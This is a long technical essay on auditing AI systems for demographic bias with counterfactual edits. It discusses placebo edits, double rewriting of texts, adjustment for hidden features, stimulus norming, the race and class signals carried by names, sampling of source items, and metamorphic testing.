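A test that compares every edit with a paraphrase might be too strict to find any effect. As a positive control, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The two Llama models flipped 87 and 96 percent of their answers, 84 and 96 percentage points more than after a paraphrase. As a negative control, they asked the same question after making the patient one year older. Four of the five measures showed no significant effect in the smaller model, and the fifth was borderline (p = 0.046).

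The positive control is an extreme case, because the correct answer depends entirely on the edit. Bias-in-Bios is better evidence that the method can detect a small bias, though detecting it took thousands of biographies. Yang and colleagues also simulated edits with known effects. The divergence test detected moderate effects reliably, while tests of flip rates rarely did. On the question about resources, for example, the smaller Llama model answered "yes" for 99 of 100 patients, so hardly any answers were near the point of flipping.

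A simpler baseline is to ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers vary. Yang and colleagues did this for MedPerturb, drawing ten answers to every prompt. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 changed the answers more than this random variation did. In 12 of those 14, the edit did not change the answers significantly more than a paraphrase did on any measure. The 12 include the gender swap on two questions in the larger model. An auditor who controlled only for sampling noise would have reported both as gender effects. The two comparisons use different statistics, so part of the drop from 14 to 2 may come from the change of test rather than the change of baseline.

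### What a null result means

A placebo edit is faulty if it changes the meaning of the text. A "fairly intense" ache may sound worse than a "somewhat intense" one, and a doctor might reasonably respond to the difference. The system's reaction to such paraphrases then includes justified changes of answer, and a real effect of gender has to exceed these as well to count as significant. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their null results as failures to distinguish the edit from the placebo.

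The samples were also small. For seven of the 14 DiscrimEval contrasts on the larger model, at least one of the five measures had a p-value below 0.05 before correction for multiple tests. Chance would produce some of these results, but a few might be significant after correction with more than 70 scenarios. The re-analysis used Llama models, so it does not overturn the earlier result on Claude 2.0.

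The DiscrimEval tests also ignore direction. The average shift was positive for all four non-white groups in both models, the kind of pattern the regression in the worked example would detect. Yang and colleagues did not use that regression because each contrast compares a group with one fixed reference person and has no opposite edit. An auditor could still compare the average signed shift from the group edit with that from the paraphrase. The divergence also changes little when a confident answer shifts, because a rise in log-odds from 5 to 6 moves the probability only from 99.3 to 99.8 percent.

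A null result against a placebo doesn't make the system safe to use. A diagnostic model that changes 15 percent of its answers after a gender swap is unreliable, even if a paraphrase changes just as many. But if the changes favour neither gender, the problem is instability rather than discrimination, and the developer would have to fix it differently.

### Placebo edits for images

The simplest placebo for an image is to run it through the editor with an instruction to change nothing. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) includes this placebo. The researchers used Qwen-Image-Edit to remove single objects from photographs and asked models whether a sentence about the picture was true, false or undetermined. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, they compared removal with the no-change instruction on 500 image-and-sentence pairs.

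| How the model answered | Flip rate, no change requested | Flip rate, object removed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first, then explanation | 3.6% | 9.4% |
| Reasoning first, then answer | 8.0% | 13.8% |

Removing an object had an effect of its own (p < 0.001). But when the model reasoned before answering, the placebo flipped more than half as many answers as the real edit. The researchers did not match the two edits for size. An editor that tries to reproduce a picture probably alters less of it than one that fills in a gap, so the placebo may understate the effect of editing itself.

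*Chartographer* (2026) uses the same idea for charts. It compares models' accuracy on original charts, on charts rebuilt without changes, and on charts rebuilt with different data. On the ChartMuseum test set, accuracy stayed about the same when charts were rebuilt without changes and fell when the data changed, so the rebuilding does not explain the drop.

Other researchers put editing traces in both the altered and the ordinary images, without measuring the traces' effect. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models answer from the image or from expectations learned in training, for example by showing them a diamond-shaped stop sign, in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*. They also used Gemini to generate or regenerate the ordinary images. Otherwise a model might have done worse on the altered images merely because a generator had made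 them.

These tests cover removed objects, signs and charts, which are easier cases than a person's gender or race. An instruction to change nothing would be too weak a placebo for the doctor's portrait, because Chen and colleagues' gender and race edits changed the face far more than the background. A closer placebo would replace the woman's face with that of another woman of the same apparent race and age, using replacements selected to alter the picture about as much as the gender edit does. The auditor could then compare the salary difference between a woman and a man with the difference between two women.

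Such a placebo has the same weakness as a paraphrase. The second woman may look more tired or more experienced, and the system may respond to that. If neither face is systematically more tired, such differences should matter less for the signed average, but they would raise the flip rate.

Simpler placebos can at least show how unstable a system is. In Chen and colleagues' audit, mirroring the portraits changed about 18 percent of the salary brackets, so a gender edit that changed a similar share would be weak evidence that the system responds to gender in particular.

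### Rewriting twice

A placebo edit shows how strongly a system responds to editing in general, but it does not remove that effect from the estimate. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) try to remove it by rewriting each text twice. They audit reward models, which score a language model's answers and stand in for human preferences during training.

One experiment used GPT-4o to change the openings of film reviews so that those starting with a vowel started with a consonant, and the reverse. This change should not affect a reward model's score. But the reviews that originally started with a vowel also contained deliberate typing errors, which GPT-4o corrected without being asked. One such review scored −7.6, and its rewrite, which started with a consonant and had no errors, scored −5.6. Comparing the two scores would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

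Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite so that it started with a vowel again. This version had no errors either and also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewritten versions gives an effect of zero, which is correct.

In general, let R be the score and Re(y, w) a rewrite of text y that sets the attribute to w, which is 1 if the attribute is present and 0 if it is absent. The estimated effect for one text is

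- R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) if the original has the attribute,
- R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if it does not.

The estimated effect of the attribute is the average over all texts, and it does not use the original text's score. Reber and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average if the generator's side effects follow the same pattern whichever way it changes the attribute, and if they add the same amount to the score whatever the attribute is.

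As errors were added to more of the words, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it. Another test used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model and estimated the effect of a review's length, which should be near zero. When reviews were selected so that longer ones were more often positive, the single-rewrite estimate drifted and the double-rewrite estimate remained stable.

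The common way to measure an attribute's effect on reward is to compare the average scores of unmatched answers, for example by subtracting the average for short answers from that for long ones. On leading reward models, this method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. NCSOFT designed one reward model to correct several biases of an earlier model, including a preference for long answers. By RATE's estimate, the improvement on length was smaller than it had seemed, and the new model may penalise complexity. These results are good evidence against comparing unmatched answers, but weaker evidence that the second rewrite is useful. The main evidence for that is the experiment with typing errors.

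RATE suits audits in which the generator leaves its own style in the text. In the earlier cover letter example, the men's versions gained 4 points from the generator's style alone. Rewriting them as women's letters again would add the same 4 points to the women's versions.

RATE removes the effect of editing itself, but not side effects that depend on which way the target attribute is changed. If a generator makes a loan application clearer when making it more formal and vaguer when making it informal, the two rewritten versions still differ in clarity. An image editor that adds smiles more often when it turns people into men would cause the same problem.

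The assumptions also imply that a second pass adds no traces beyond those left by the first. This holds for typing errors, since GPT-4o can correct them only once. An editor that lightens a person's skin a little on every pass would violate the assumptions.

### Adjusting for hidden features

To handle side effects that do vary with the attribute, the auditor has to estimate what else changed. Balakrishnan and colleagues did this with a regression on features that people had rated, which misses any feature nobody thought to rate. Imai and Nakamura instead use the generator's internal representation of the text, the long list of numbers from which the generator produces words.

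The auditor cannot simply hold all of these numbers fixed. They contain everything needed to reproduce the text, including whether a candidate's biography mentions military service. Among biographies with identical numbers, either all mention it or none do, and there is nothing to compare. Imai and Nakamura therefore reduce the list to the features that help to predict the outcome, in four steps:

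1. An open language model repeats each biography word for word, and the researcher saves its internal representation. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, this is a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. A neural network compresses the list and uses the result to predict voters' ratings, with separate predictions for biographies with and without military service. Imai and Nakamura call the compressed list a deconfounder.
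3. Another model uses the deconfounder to estimate the probability π that a biography mentions military service.
4. The estimated effect is the average, over all ratings, of

μ₁ − μ₀ + T(Y − μ₁)/π − (1 − T)(Y − μ₀)/(1 − π).

Y is the actual rating, T is 1 if the biography mentions military service and 0 otherwise, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the predicted ratings with and without it. The last two terms correct the predictions where they differ from the actual ratings. They give the most weight to unusual cases, such as a veteran whose biography otherwise reads like a non-veteran's. Imai and Nakamura fit the models on one part of the data and apply them to another, so that the models cannot memorise the ratings.

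The method requires that readers be randomly assigned to biographies and that the generator be deterministic, always producing the same text from the same internal representation. It also relies on two assumptions introduced earlier, that the attribute and the hidden features are functions of the text and that they are separable. Separability is the hardest of these requirements to meet.

In the experiment with voters, the new method estimated that military service raised a candidate's rating by 4.9 points out of 100, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.9 to 8.6. Two older methods, which learn their own representation of the text, gave estimates of −4.3 and +45.7 points. An effect of 46 points is hard to believe, but the true effect is unknown, so simulations with a known effect are better evidence. In simulations where separability held, the new method had little bias, and its 95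 percent confidence intervals contained the true value about 95 percent of the time. When the attribute and the hidden features were overlapping topics, every method failed.

Researchers can look for this failure in the estimates of π. If many are close to 0 or 1, the deconfounder nearly determines the attribute, and there are too few comparable texts with and without the attribute. Imai and Nakamura also suggest changing only the attribute in the texts, collecting new ratings and checking that the estimated effect stays the same.

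An auditor could replace the voters with an AI system. The generator's weights must be open, but the auditor can still use pictures from a closed editor because an open model can reproduce them. In Imai and Nakamura's study of protest photographs, two versions of Stable Diffusion reproduced the pictures and led to similar estimates. The method also needs many different items. The experiment with voters used 5,291 ratings, only 362 of them for biographies that mentioned military service, so an audit with 80 portraits would be far too small. For perceived gender, a deconfounder that captures beards would nearly determine the attribute.

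### Changing a feature inside the generator

Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, also use the generator's internals, to make the edit as well as to correct for its side effects. They start with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity down into thousands of features, few of which are active at once. In transcripts of public comments at Californian council meetings, for example, they look for features that distinguish civil from uncivil comments. They then strengthen one feature by varying amounts while the model writes.

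This gives finer control than an instruction to be more civil, but strengthening one feature usually changes others too. Feldman and colleagues measure how strongly the feature appears in each finished text and compare the top fifth with the bottom fifth. They adjust for other differences using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a text's content. But the embeddings predict almost perfectly which group a text belongs to, an obstacle Imai and Nakamura also faced.

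They solve this by predicting each number in the embedding from the group and keeping only the remainder, a step called residualisation. They prove that the remaining bias is at most 2Lδ, where δ is the largest remaining difference in other features between comparable texts in the two groups, and L is the most that the outcome can change per unit of difference. If the outcome were a salary that changes by at most $1,500 per year of apparent age, and comparable texts in the two groups still differed by up to two years, the bias would be at most $6,000.

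The method was tested on texts from three language models, using simulated outcomes with a true average effect of 5. Adjusting for the remainders gave much less bias than adjusting for the full embeddings.

The simulations probably overstate how well the method works. Suppose the texts in the top fifth are 20 words longer on average, and longer texts get better scores. Residualisation predicts length from the group and keeps only the remainder. This removes the average difference from the controls, so the analysis can no longer correct for it. The bound allows for this through δ, but Feldman and colleagues generated the simulated outcomes from the remainders, so any difference removed this way could not affect those outcomes. An auditor who suspects that length matters can measure it and add it to the controls separately.

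## Validating stimuli with human raters: methods from psychology

An auditor can correct for the length of a text because a program can count its words, but has to ask people how friendly or tired a doctor looks in an edited portrait. Psychologists have long collected such ratings for the photographs and descriptions they use in experiments, and an auditor can borrow their procedures.

### Norming

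Norming means having independent raters score every stimulus before the experiment begins. With face photographs, psychologists typically show each rater ten or fifteen faces. The rater estimates each person's age, names the apparent race and gender, and scores the face from 1 to 7 on qualities such as attractiveness, trustworthiness and anger. Researchers can then pick, for example, Black and White faces with similar attractiveness scores.

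For the doctor's portrait, raters would score perceived gender and the features most likely to influence a salary recommendation, such as age, attractiveness and expression. They should also judge how realistic each picture looks, since generators can produce more convincing images of some groups than of others. Each rater should see only one version of a source photograph, because someone who sees both may guess the study's purpose and adjust their scores.

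Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, show how to decide on the number of ratings. They needed generated faces that people reliably recognise as generated, so they had people rate faces from 0 (definitely human) to 100 (definitely AI). The number of ratings per image is

n = (1.96 × σ / E)²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the ratings for one image and E is the margin of error for a 95 percent confidence interval. With an expected σ of 20 points and a margin of 6, the formula gives 43. Mitrevska and colleagues aimed for about 40. They excluded nine people who had answered too fast, which left 169, and the margin came out at 4.8 points on average.

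An auditor needs the difference between the two versions' scores, which is less certain than either score. If 40 people rate the male version of a portrait and 40 others rate the female version, again with a standard deviation of 20, the margin of error for the difference is about 9 points. That is too wide to show whether the man in a single pair smiles slightly more than the woman. Over 40 such pairs, the margin for the average difference shrinks to about 1.4 points, or somewhat more if the same people rate many of the pictures. This average difference is the δ in the salary example.

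A difference that is not statistically significant may still be large enough to matter. Suppose the men score 2 points higher on smiling, with a margin of error of 5 points. The true difference could be zero or as much as 7 points. If the system adds $500 for each point, smiling could account for up to $3,500 of the gap. The auditor should decide in advance how large a difference is tolerable and accept the pictures only if the whole interval lies within that limit. The $500 figure can't come from the raters, because it depends on the system.

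An auditor who selects stimuli by their ratings, keeping only faces that every rater classifies as male or female without hesitation, will end up with very typical-looking men and women. If the target system responds more strongly to such faces, the audit will overstate the gap between men and women in actual use.

### Manipulation checks

A manipulation check tests whether people perceive the change the researcher intended. *Biases in COVID-19 Medical Resource Dilemmas*, an experiment with short descriptions of people, first had 100 Americans guess race and gender from 31 names. It used 24 of the names, each classified correctly by at least 80 percent of the raters.

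In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) recommends similar checks for AI-generated text and image stimuli. Experts first look for possible confounds. A pilot study then tests whether people perceive the intended change and find the material realistic, and a final test uses people from the experiment's target population. Lin argues that researchers may rework their prompts freely because they only have to validate the finished stimulus.

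A successful check shows that the target attribute changed (correctness), but not that everything else stayed the same (specificity). The raters in the name check answered questions about race and gender but not social class, so a name that also suggested poverty would have passed.

A direct question can also create the perception it is meant to measure. Someone asked to name an applicant's race will think about race, while an employer skimming a résumé may not.

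The share of people who perceive the cue also affects the size of the result. If the cue works only through perceived race, then

observed gap = effect of perceived race × (share who perceive the Black name as Black − share who perceive the White name as Black).

Suppose employers call back applicants they perceive as Black 4 percentage points less often. If 90 percent of employers read one name as Black and 5 percent read the other as Black, the callback gap between the names will be 4 × 0.85 = 3.4 points. If only 60 percent read the first name as Black, the gap will be 4 × 0.55 = 2.2 points, although the employers are no less biased. Dividing the observed gap by the difference in perception recovers the 4 points in both cases, but it gives a wrong answer if the name affects employers in any other way.

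### Information equivalence

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, give a formal account of this problem. Let Z be the cue, which takes the value 0 or 1, and let B<sub>i</sub> be person i's beliefs about background features that the target attribute does not affect. The two versions are information equivalent if

B<sub>i</sub>(Z = 1) = B<sub>i</sub>(Z = 0) for every person i.

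Switching the cue must leave these other beliefs unchanged. Otherwise, the difference in answers may not match the effect of the attribute, even though the researcher assigned the versions at random.

Dafoe and colleagues tested this with 3,080 Americans, who read about a country building nuclear weapons and said whether they would support attacking it. Half read that the country was a democracy and half that it was not. Everyone also answered ten questions about the country's background, such as its region, wealth, main religion and trade with the United States. The questions were about the country ten years earlier, so that respondents would not treat the answers as results of democracy. Dafoe and colleagues call these questions placebo tests. Unlike the placebo edits described earlier, the tests don't change the stimulus.

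They compared several ways of describing the country:

| Description | Background beliefs about the democracy and the non-democracy |
|---|---|
| States only whether the country is a democracy | Differed on all ten questions |
| Adds that the situation is general and not about a specific country | Differed about as much |
| Adds details of military strength, trade and alliances | Differed less on trade, alliances and closely related matters, but still greatly on region, wealth, religion, race and oil |
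| Explains that democracy survived or fell because a gunman wounded or killed the president | Differed much less on most questions |

The last description works because a bullet's path is unrelated to a country's wealth or religion. Dafoe and colleagues call it an embedded natural experiment. This description changed beliefs about whether the country was a democracy nearly as much as the others did. All of the descriptions would therefore have passed a manipulation check, including those that also changed beliefs about religion and oil.

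The main result, that people were less willing to attack a democracy, held with every description. A failure of information equivalence therefore doesn't prove a conclusion wrong, but it leaves open what caused the effect.

Respondents' background beliefs mostly changed in line with real-world correlations. They thought the democracy was richer and more likely to be a mainly Christian country allied with the United States. An auditor can use this pattern to choose background questions. For example, if male doctors in a country are on average older and more often surgeons than female doctors, the auditor should ask raters to estimate the age and speciality of the doctor in each portrait.

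The most common remedy is to add details to the test case, as Chen and colleagues' biographies do for the doctors. But each detail mainly controls what people believe about that detail and closely related matters, and too many details can make a case implausible. A natural experiment would be more thorough, but Dafoe and colleagues find it difficult to imagine one that assigns a person's race at random.

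Even an explicit lottery can fail to equalize background beliefs. In another of their experiments, employees either won or lost a draw for free childcare places at their firm. Beliefs about the firm still differed, though less than when the description had no lottery. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that the winners may have assumed the firm had many places and the losers that it had few.

### What names signal

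Dafoe and colleagues also repeated a study of attitudes to welfare applicants with names such as Emily and Latoya. Adding an assessment of the applicant as a worker made some beliefs about the two groups more similar, including beliefs about work experience and criminal record. But respondents still had different beliefs about whether the applicant had grown up poor and would soon have another child. A preference for Emily could therefore reflect assumptions about poverty as well as hostility to Black people.

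Names differ greatly in what they signal. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) asked 7,881 people which race they associated with first names, some shown with a surname. Gaddis chose the names from New York State birth records, which include the mother's race and education.

| Education of mothers who chose the name | Black names perceived as Black | White names perceived as White |
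|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 91.8% | 64.0% |
| Middle half | 76.8% | 73.2% |
| Highest quarter | 59.5% | 75.7% |

The figures for White names are low partly because some respondents saw them with Black or Hispanic surnames.

The names that people most reliably recognise as Black, such as DaShawn and Tanisha, are more common among children of less educated mothers. An auditor who chooses names that signal race clearly therefore tends to signal class as well. Names such as Jalen and Nia avoid some of this but signal race more weakly. If an audit finds a smaller gap with Jalen than with DaShawn, the weaker race signal or the weaker class signal could explain it.

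Birth records can help separate the race a name signals from the social class it signals. About 92 percent of boys named DaQuan have Black mothers, and the same is true of boys named Jabari, but only 13 percent of the mothers who chose DaQuan had attended college, compared with 57 percent for Jabari. Records of who has a name don't establish how people perceive it, though. Gaddis found 89 studies that had used names to signal race in real applications and requests, and fewer than one in five had tested how people perceived the names.

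Surnames also affect perceived race. People perceived the Black first names as Black 82.5 percent of the time with a typically Black surname, 75 percent with no surname and 66.5 percent with a typically White one. Gaddis mentions three hiring experiments from about the same time that reached different conclusions about racial discrimination. The one that found no discrimination paired generic or White first names with Black surnames, so employers may not have noticed the racial signal.

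Later work measured perceptions of class directly. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) combined five surveys covering 11,530 respondents and 1,000 full names. On average, respondents thought that people with Black names had less education and income than people with White or Asian names, and that people with Hispanic names had still less.

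In one of the surveys, respondents also learned the person's education. They still assigned people with Black names to a lower social class than people with White names when both had finished high school or both had a state university degree. The gap was much smaller, but still significant, when both had an Ivy League degree. Giving two applicants the same qualification therefore does not ensure that readers imagine the same background.

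By contrast, Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that the employers in their experiment inferred class from names. Both results could be right. Crabtree and colleagues point out that their own surveys prompted people to think about class, whereas nobody prompts a hiring manager to.

Crabtree and colleagues also describe two ways to interpret the link between race and class. If assumptions about class are part of how racial discrimination works, removing them from the stimuli would remove part of the effect being studied. A researcher who wants to measure the effect of race apart from class needs names matched on perceived class, or a design that varies race and class separately. They endorse neither view in general and ask researchers to state which effect they want to measure, a choice an auditor also faces with the doctor's hair.

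Names can signal citizenship as well as race and class. In *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023) published ratings of 600 full names by 4,026 people, covering race, education, income and citizenship. Respondents were about 20 percentage points less likely to think a person was a US citizen if the name was Hispanic rather than White. If a loan system approves fewer applicants with Hispanic names, it might be responding to assumed citizenship. An auditor can use the ratings to look for Hispanic and White names that differ less in perceived citizenship.

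The results also depend on who rates the names. Respondents identified the race associated with a name 85 percent of the time for names from their own group and 71 percent of the time for other names. Names that work well with one group of raters may therefore be unclear to another.

### Why source items have to be sampled

A small set of pictures supports only a narrow conclusion, even if the pictures are perfectly normed. Eight photographs of doctors, for example, are a small sample of those the auditor might have used, and the system's gender gap may be larger for some photographs than for others.

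The psychologist Herbert Clark raised this problem in 1973 for studies of language, in which researchers tested a limited list of words and drew conclusions about words in general. In 1999, Gary Wells and Paul Windschitl made a similar argument about social psychology. If one man and one woman represent everyone of their gender, anything else that differs between the two could explain the result. In 2012, Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny showed how to treat stimuli as a random factor, so that the analysis counts them as a sample from a larger population, as it does with participants.

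If an auditor compares a male and a female version of each of n source photographs and repeats each comparison m times, the variance of the average gap is

Var = σ<sub>s</sub>² / n + σ<sub>e</sub>² / (n × m).

σ<sub>s</sub> is the standard deviation of the true gap from one source photograph to another, and σ<sub>e</sub> is the random noise in a single comparison. More repeats shrink only the second term.

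Suppose the true gap varies between photographs with a standard deviation of $4,000, and a single comparison has noise of $10,000. The standard error, the square root of the variance, is then:

| Source photographs | Comparisons per photograph | Total comparisons | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 8 | $3,810 |
| 8 | 50 | 400 | $1,500 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 8,000 | $1,420 |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | $810 |
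| 80 | 5 | 400 | $670 |

With eight photographs, the standard error cannot fall below $4,000 / √8, or about $1,414, however many queries the auditor runs. Using ten times as many photographs cuts the standard error by more than half without adding queries.

To see what this does to a conclusion, suppose the eight photographs, with 50 comparisons each, have these average gaps in favour of men:

$9,000, $6,000, $4,000, $2,000, $1,000, $0, −$2,000, −$4,000.

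Their mean is $2,000 and their standard deviation about $4,240, so the standard error is $4,240 / √8, or $1,500. A gap 1.3 standard errors from zero could easily be due to the choice of photographs (p is about 0.2). An analyst who treated the 400 comparisons as independent would calculate a standard error of about $540 and report a highly significant gap. Lin lists this mistake, called pseudoreplication, among the common failures in research on language models. Analysts can avoid it by first averaging the results for each source item, as in this example, or by using a multilevel model, which estimates the variation between items and the noise together, though Lin advises corrected methods when there are few items.

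Chen and colleagues' salary test has this structure, with 40 pairs made from eight photographs per occupation. In the earlier calculation, editing errors alone gave a standard error of about $800. But the five pairs from each photograph share clothes, pose and background. If the true gap also varies between photographs with a standard deviation of $4,000, the standard error doubles to about $1,600.

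The biographies are also a sample. Every photograph appears with the same fifty, so if the gap depends on the biography, adding photographs won't reduce the uncertainty that comes from sampling biographies.

An auditor who wants to draw conclusions only about these eight photographs can drop the first term of the formula, but few people would care about such a result. For a broader claim, the photographs should resemble a random sample of the pictures the system will process in use. Generating images of eighty synthetic doctors is an easy way to increase n, but it helps less if the generator keeps producing similar faces, as Geradts found for some groups.

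### Generated pictures in a field experiment

The economists Evsyukova, Rusche and Mill (2024) used generated faces that met many of these requirements in *LinkedOut?*, an experiment on the networking site LinkedIn. They created more than 400 profiles of fictitious young men with business degrees. Each profile had a twin with an equivalent CV and a picture of the same generated man as a member of the other race. An algorithm changed skin tone and facial features but left expression, hairstyle, clothing and background unchanged. The profiles had names common among both Black and White men, such as Michael, so only the picture signalled race.

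Evsyukova and colleagues first tested the pictures on people online. Participants could not identify the pictures as fake, and they clearly recognised the intended race. They also rated the Black and White men very similarly on looks, authenticity, intelligence and other qualities. These tests cover realism, the manipulation check and some of the beliefs that matter for information equivalence.

The profiles then sent connection requests to about 20,000 users. Each user received one request from a Black profile and one from a White profile, four weeks apart. Users accepted 23 percent of the requests from Black profiles and 26 percent of those from White profiles, a relative difference of 13 percent based on the unrounded rates. Every profile had its own picture, so one unusually likeable face could not have produced the result.

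In the second stage, Evsyukova and colleagues swapped the race shown in the pictures on half of the profiles and asked the new contacts for career advice. Black and White profiles with the same contacts received equal numbers of replies. Because the test depended on people not noticing the swap, the researchers compared swapped and unswapped profiles and found no difference in views, blocks or lost connections. The Black profiles' disadvantage came almost entirely from having fewer and different contacts.

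Mill told The Journalist's Resource that pictures give "a very un-noisy signal" of race. But Crabtree and colleagues, in their study of names and class, warn that photographs may carry even more extra information than names. This warning applies most clearly to photographs of different people. Twins made from one face differ in fewer ways, but a Black man's picture might still suggest a poorer background to some users. The similar ratings for intelligence only partly rule this out, because raters may hide a stereotype when asked about it directly.

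The conclusion is also limited because Evsyukova and colleagues kept the young men's hair the same while measuring the response to skin tone and facial features. Black men who wear their hair differently might face a larger or smaller disadvantage.

*From Prompts to Preferences* (Brauner, 2026) presents a free platform for studies in which people choose between options that vary in several attributes at once. The researcher specifies the attributes, and a language model or image generator turns each combination into a short text or a picture. The platform saves every prompt and picture because the same prompt can give a different result later.

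The design varies the attributes almost independently, but the generator might not. Even if the plan calls for equal numbers of friendly and unfriendly robots of each size, an image model could draw the small ones with friendlier faces, and only ratings of the pictures would reveal this. Researchers can also replace pictures they dislike, but an auditor who does this should count the discarded pictures by group, as with a realism filter.

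### Applying human ratings to AI systems

Human ratings were the right standard for the LinkedIn experiment because people decided whether to accept the requests. But an AI system may respond to features that no rater would mention, so a pair that passes every human check may still be confounded. Lin describes research in which language models' moral judgements changed dramatically when the label "Case 1" became "(A)". Human raters would hardly treat this as a difference between two dilemmas.

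Ratings don't fully capture people's responses either. In a laboratory study with 30 people, Mitrevska and colleagues found no difference between generated and real faces in the brain responses they measured, but eye tracking showed that people's gaze rested on the generated faces for shorter periods at a time, so using only one of these measures would have led to a different conclusion.

Human judgement is still the proper test of correctness for perceived gender, but only a partial test of specificity. An auditor can supplement it by putting the norming questions to the target system as well. For example, the auditor can ask a vision-language model to estimate the age, expression and likely speciality of the doctor in each version. Yang and colleagues' question "Is this patient male?" was a manipulation check of this kind. For names, the auditor can ask a language model about the person's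 likely education and citizenship. If the model estimates a lower level of education for Lakisha than for Emily, the name also signals class to that model.

Auditors should interpret the answers carefully, because a system can respond differently to a direct question than in another task, as in Fraser and Kiritchenko's test with the prison jumpsuit. Lin notes that language models have agreed with both "I am an introvert" and "I am an extrovert", so an auditor should ask each question in several forms. Some systems return only a score and can't answer questions. For those, the auditor has to vary only the suspected feature and measure whether the score changes.

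## Automated checks from fairness and software testing

People cannot rate every picture in an audit with thousands of generated pairs, so auditors also use automated checks. Several come from software testing, where engineers often have to test a program without knowing the correct output.

### Testing without a correct answer

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, discuss a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network. If it reports a distance of 34 from point c to point a, nobody can easily check whether a shorter route exists. But if every road runs both ways, the distance from a to c must be the same. If the program reports 34 in one direction and, say, 31 in the other, the tester can tell it has a bug without knowing the right distance.

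Testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication:

R<sub>in</sub>(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R<sub>out</sub>(f(x₁), f(x₂)).

Here f is the program under test, x₁ is the original input and x₂ is a second input made from it. Whenever the inputs satisfy R<sub>in</sub>, the outputs must satisfy R<sub>out</sub>. In the route example, R<sub>in</sub> requires the second query to swap the end points, and R<sub>out</sub> requires equal distances.

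A fairness audit has the same form. R<sub>in</sub> requires two portraits to show the same doctor and differ only in perceived gender, and R<sub>out</sub> requires equal salaries. *GenFair* (2025) tests language models for bias this way, and the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) lists other tools that do.

The auditor doesn't need to know what the doctor should earn, but this also limits the test, because a system that underpays both versions by $50,000 passes. Cho and colleagues used questions with known answers, and in about 27 percent of their tests the model satisfied the relation but answered the original question incorrectly.

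The implication also doesn't apply to pairs that violate R<sub>in</sub>. If the editor adds a smile to the man, two different salaries don't break the rule. A testing program can't detect the failed edit, so it compares the outputs as if the edit had worked and reports a fault that may not exist. A failed edit can also produce an undeserved pass.

### How many alarms are real

Cho and colleagues measured how often such alarms are false for language models. They collected 191 metamorphic relations from 44 papers and implemented 36 of them. One such relation is that a paraphrased question should get the same answer. In about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, the relations failed 18 percent of the time on average. They examined 967 of the failures by hand and judged 62 percent to be real faults.

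The study sampled equally from every combination of relation, task and model, so the 62 percent is not the rate for all failures. It also left out papers that tested only for bias, so the rate in a fairness audit could be higher or lower.

Faulty rewriting was the most common cause of false alarms. One rewrite was supposed to add a spelling mistake to a question about the capital of Chile, but produced "apitpul", which is too garbled to expect a model to understand. Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs, because the similarity score was sometimes too low when "unknown" and a differently worded reply meant the same thing. CAFFE also scores the similarity of free-text answers, so it could produce the same error.

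An auditor can't take a consistent difference in outputs across repeated runs as evidence that the pair of inputs is sound. Cho and colleagues ran the failed tests ten times in total. Of the false alarms that came from faulty rewriting, 46 percent failed all ten times, compared with 21 percent of the real faults. The faulty text is the same in every run, so a reasonable response to it recurs and the test fails again.

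### Invalid pictures and changed labels

Tools that generate test pictures for image classifiers similarly assume that a picture's label stays correct after they change it. They start from a picture with a known label, alter it until the classifier gives a different answer, and count the new answer as an error. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, tested this assumption by running five tools on handwritten digits, photographs of house numbers and ordinary photographs, and asking 220 people what the resulting pictures showed. They called a picture valid if people recognised it as the kind of thing the classifier should handle, such as a house number.

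Most of the pictures were valid, but many no longer matched their original label. Among the valid house numbers, only 38 percent on average still showed the original digit, a 5. Sinvad, which alters pictures through a generative model, did especially badly. People recognised 90 percent of its pictures as house numbers, but only 9 percent of those still showed a 5. A classifier that no longer labels the others as "5" has not made a mistake. The equivalent problem in a salary audit would be a realistic portrait of a different person.

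Newer generators reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds of generator with the help of 364 human assessors. The table shows two of them, each of which made small changes to pictures of one object.

| Generator | Starting object | Shows a recognisable object | Of those, still shows the starting object |
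|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | Teddy bear | 74% | 37% |
| Diffusion model | Teddy bear | 92% | 49% |
| GAN | Pizza | 89% | 47% |
| Diffusion model | Pizza | 99% | 93% |

The search method probably contributes to these failures. The tool makes small random changes, keeps the versions that most reduce the classifier's confidence in the correct label, and stops at the first misclassification. Turning the teddy bear into something else is an effective way to cause a misclassification.

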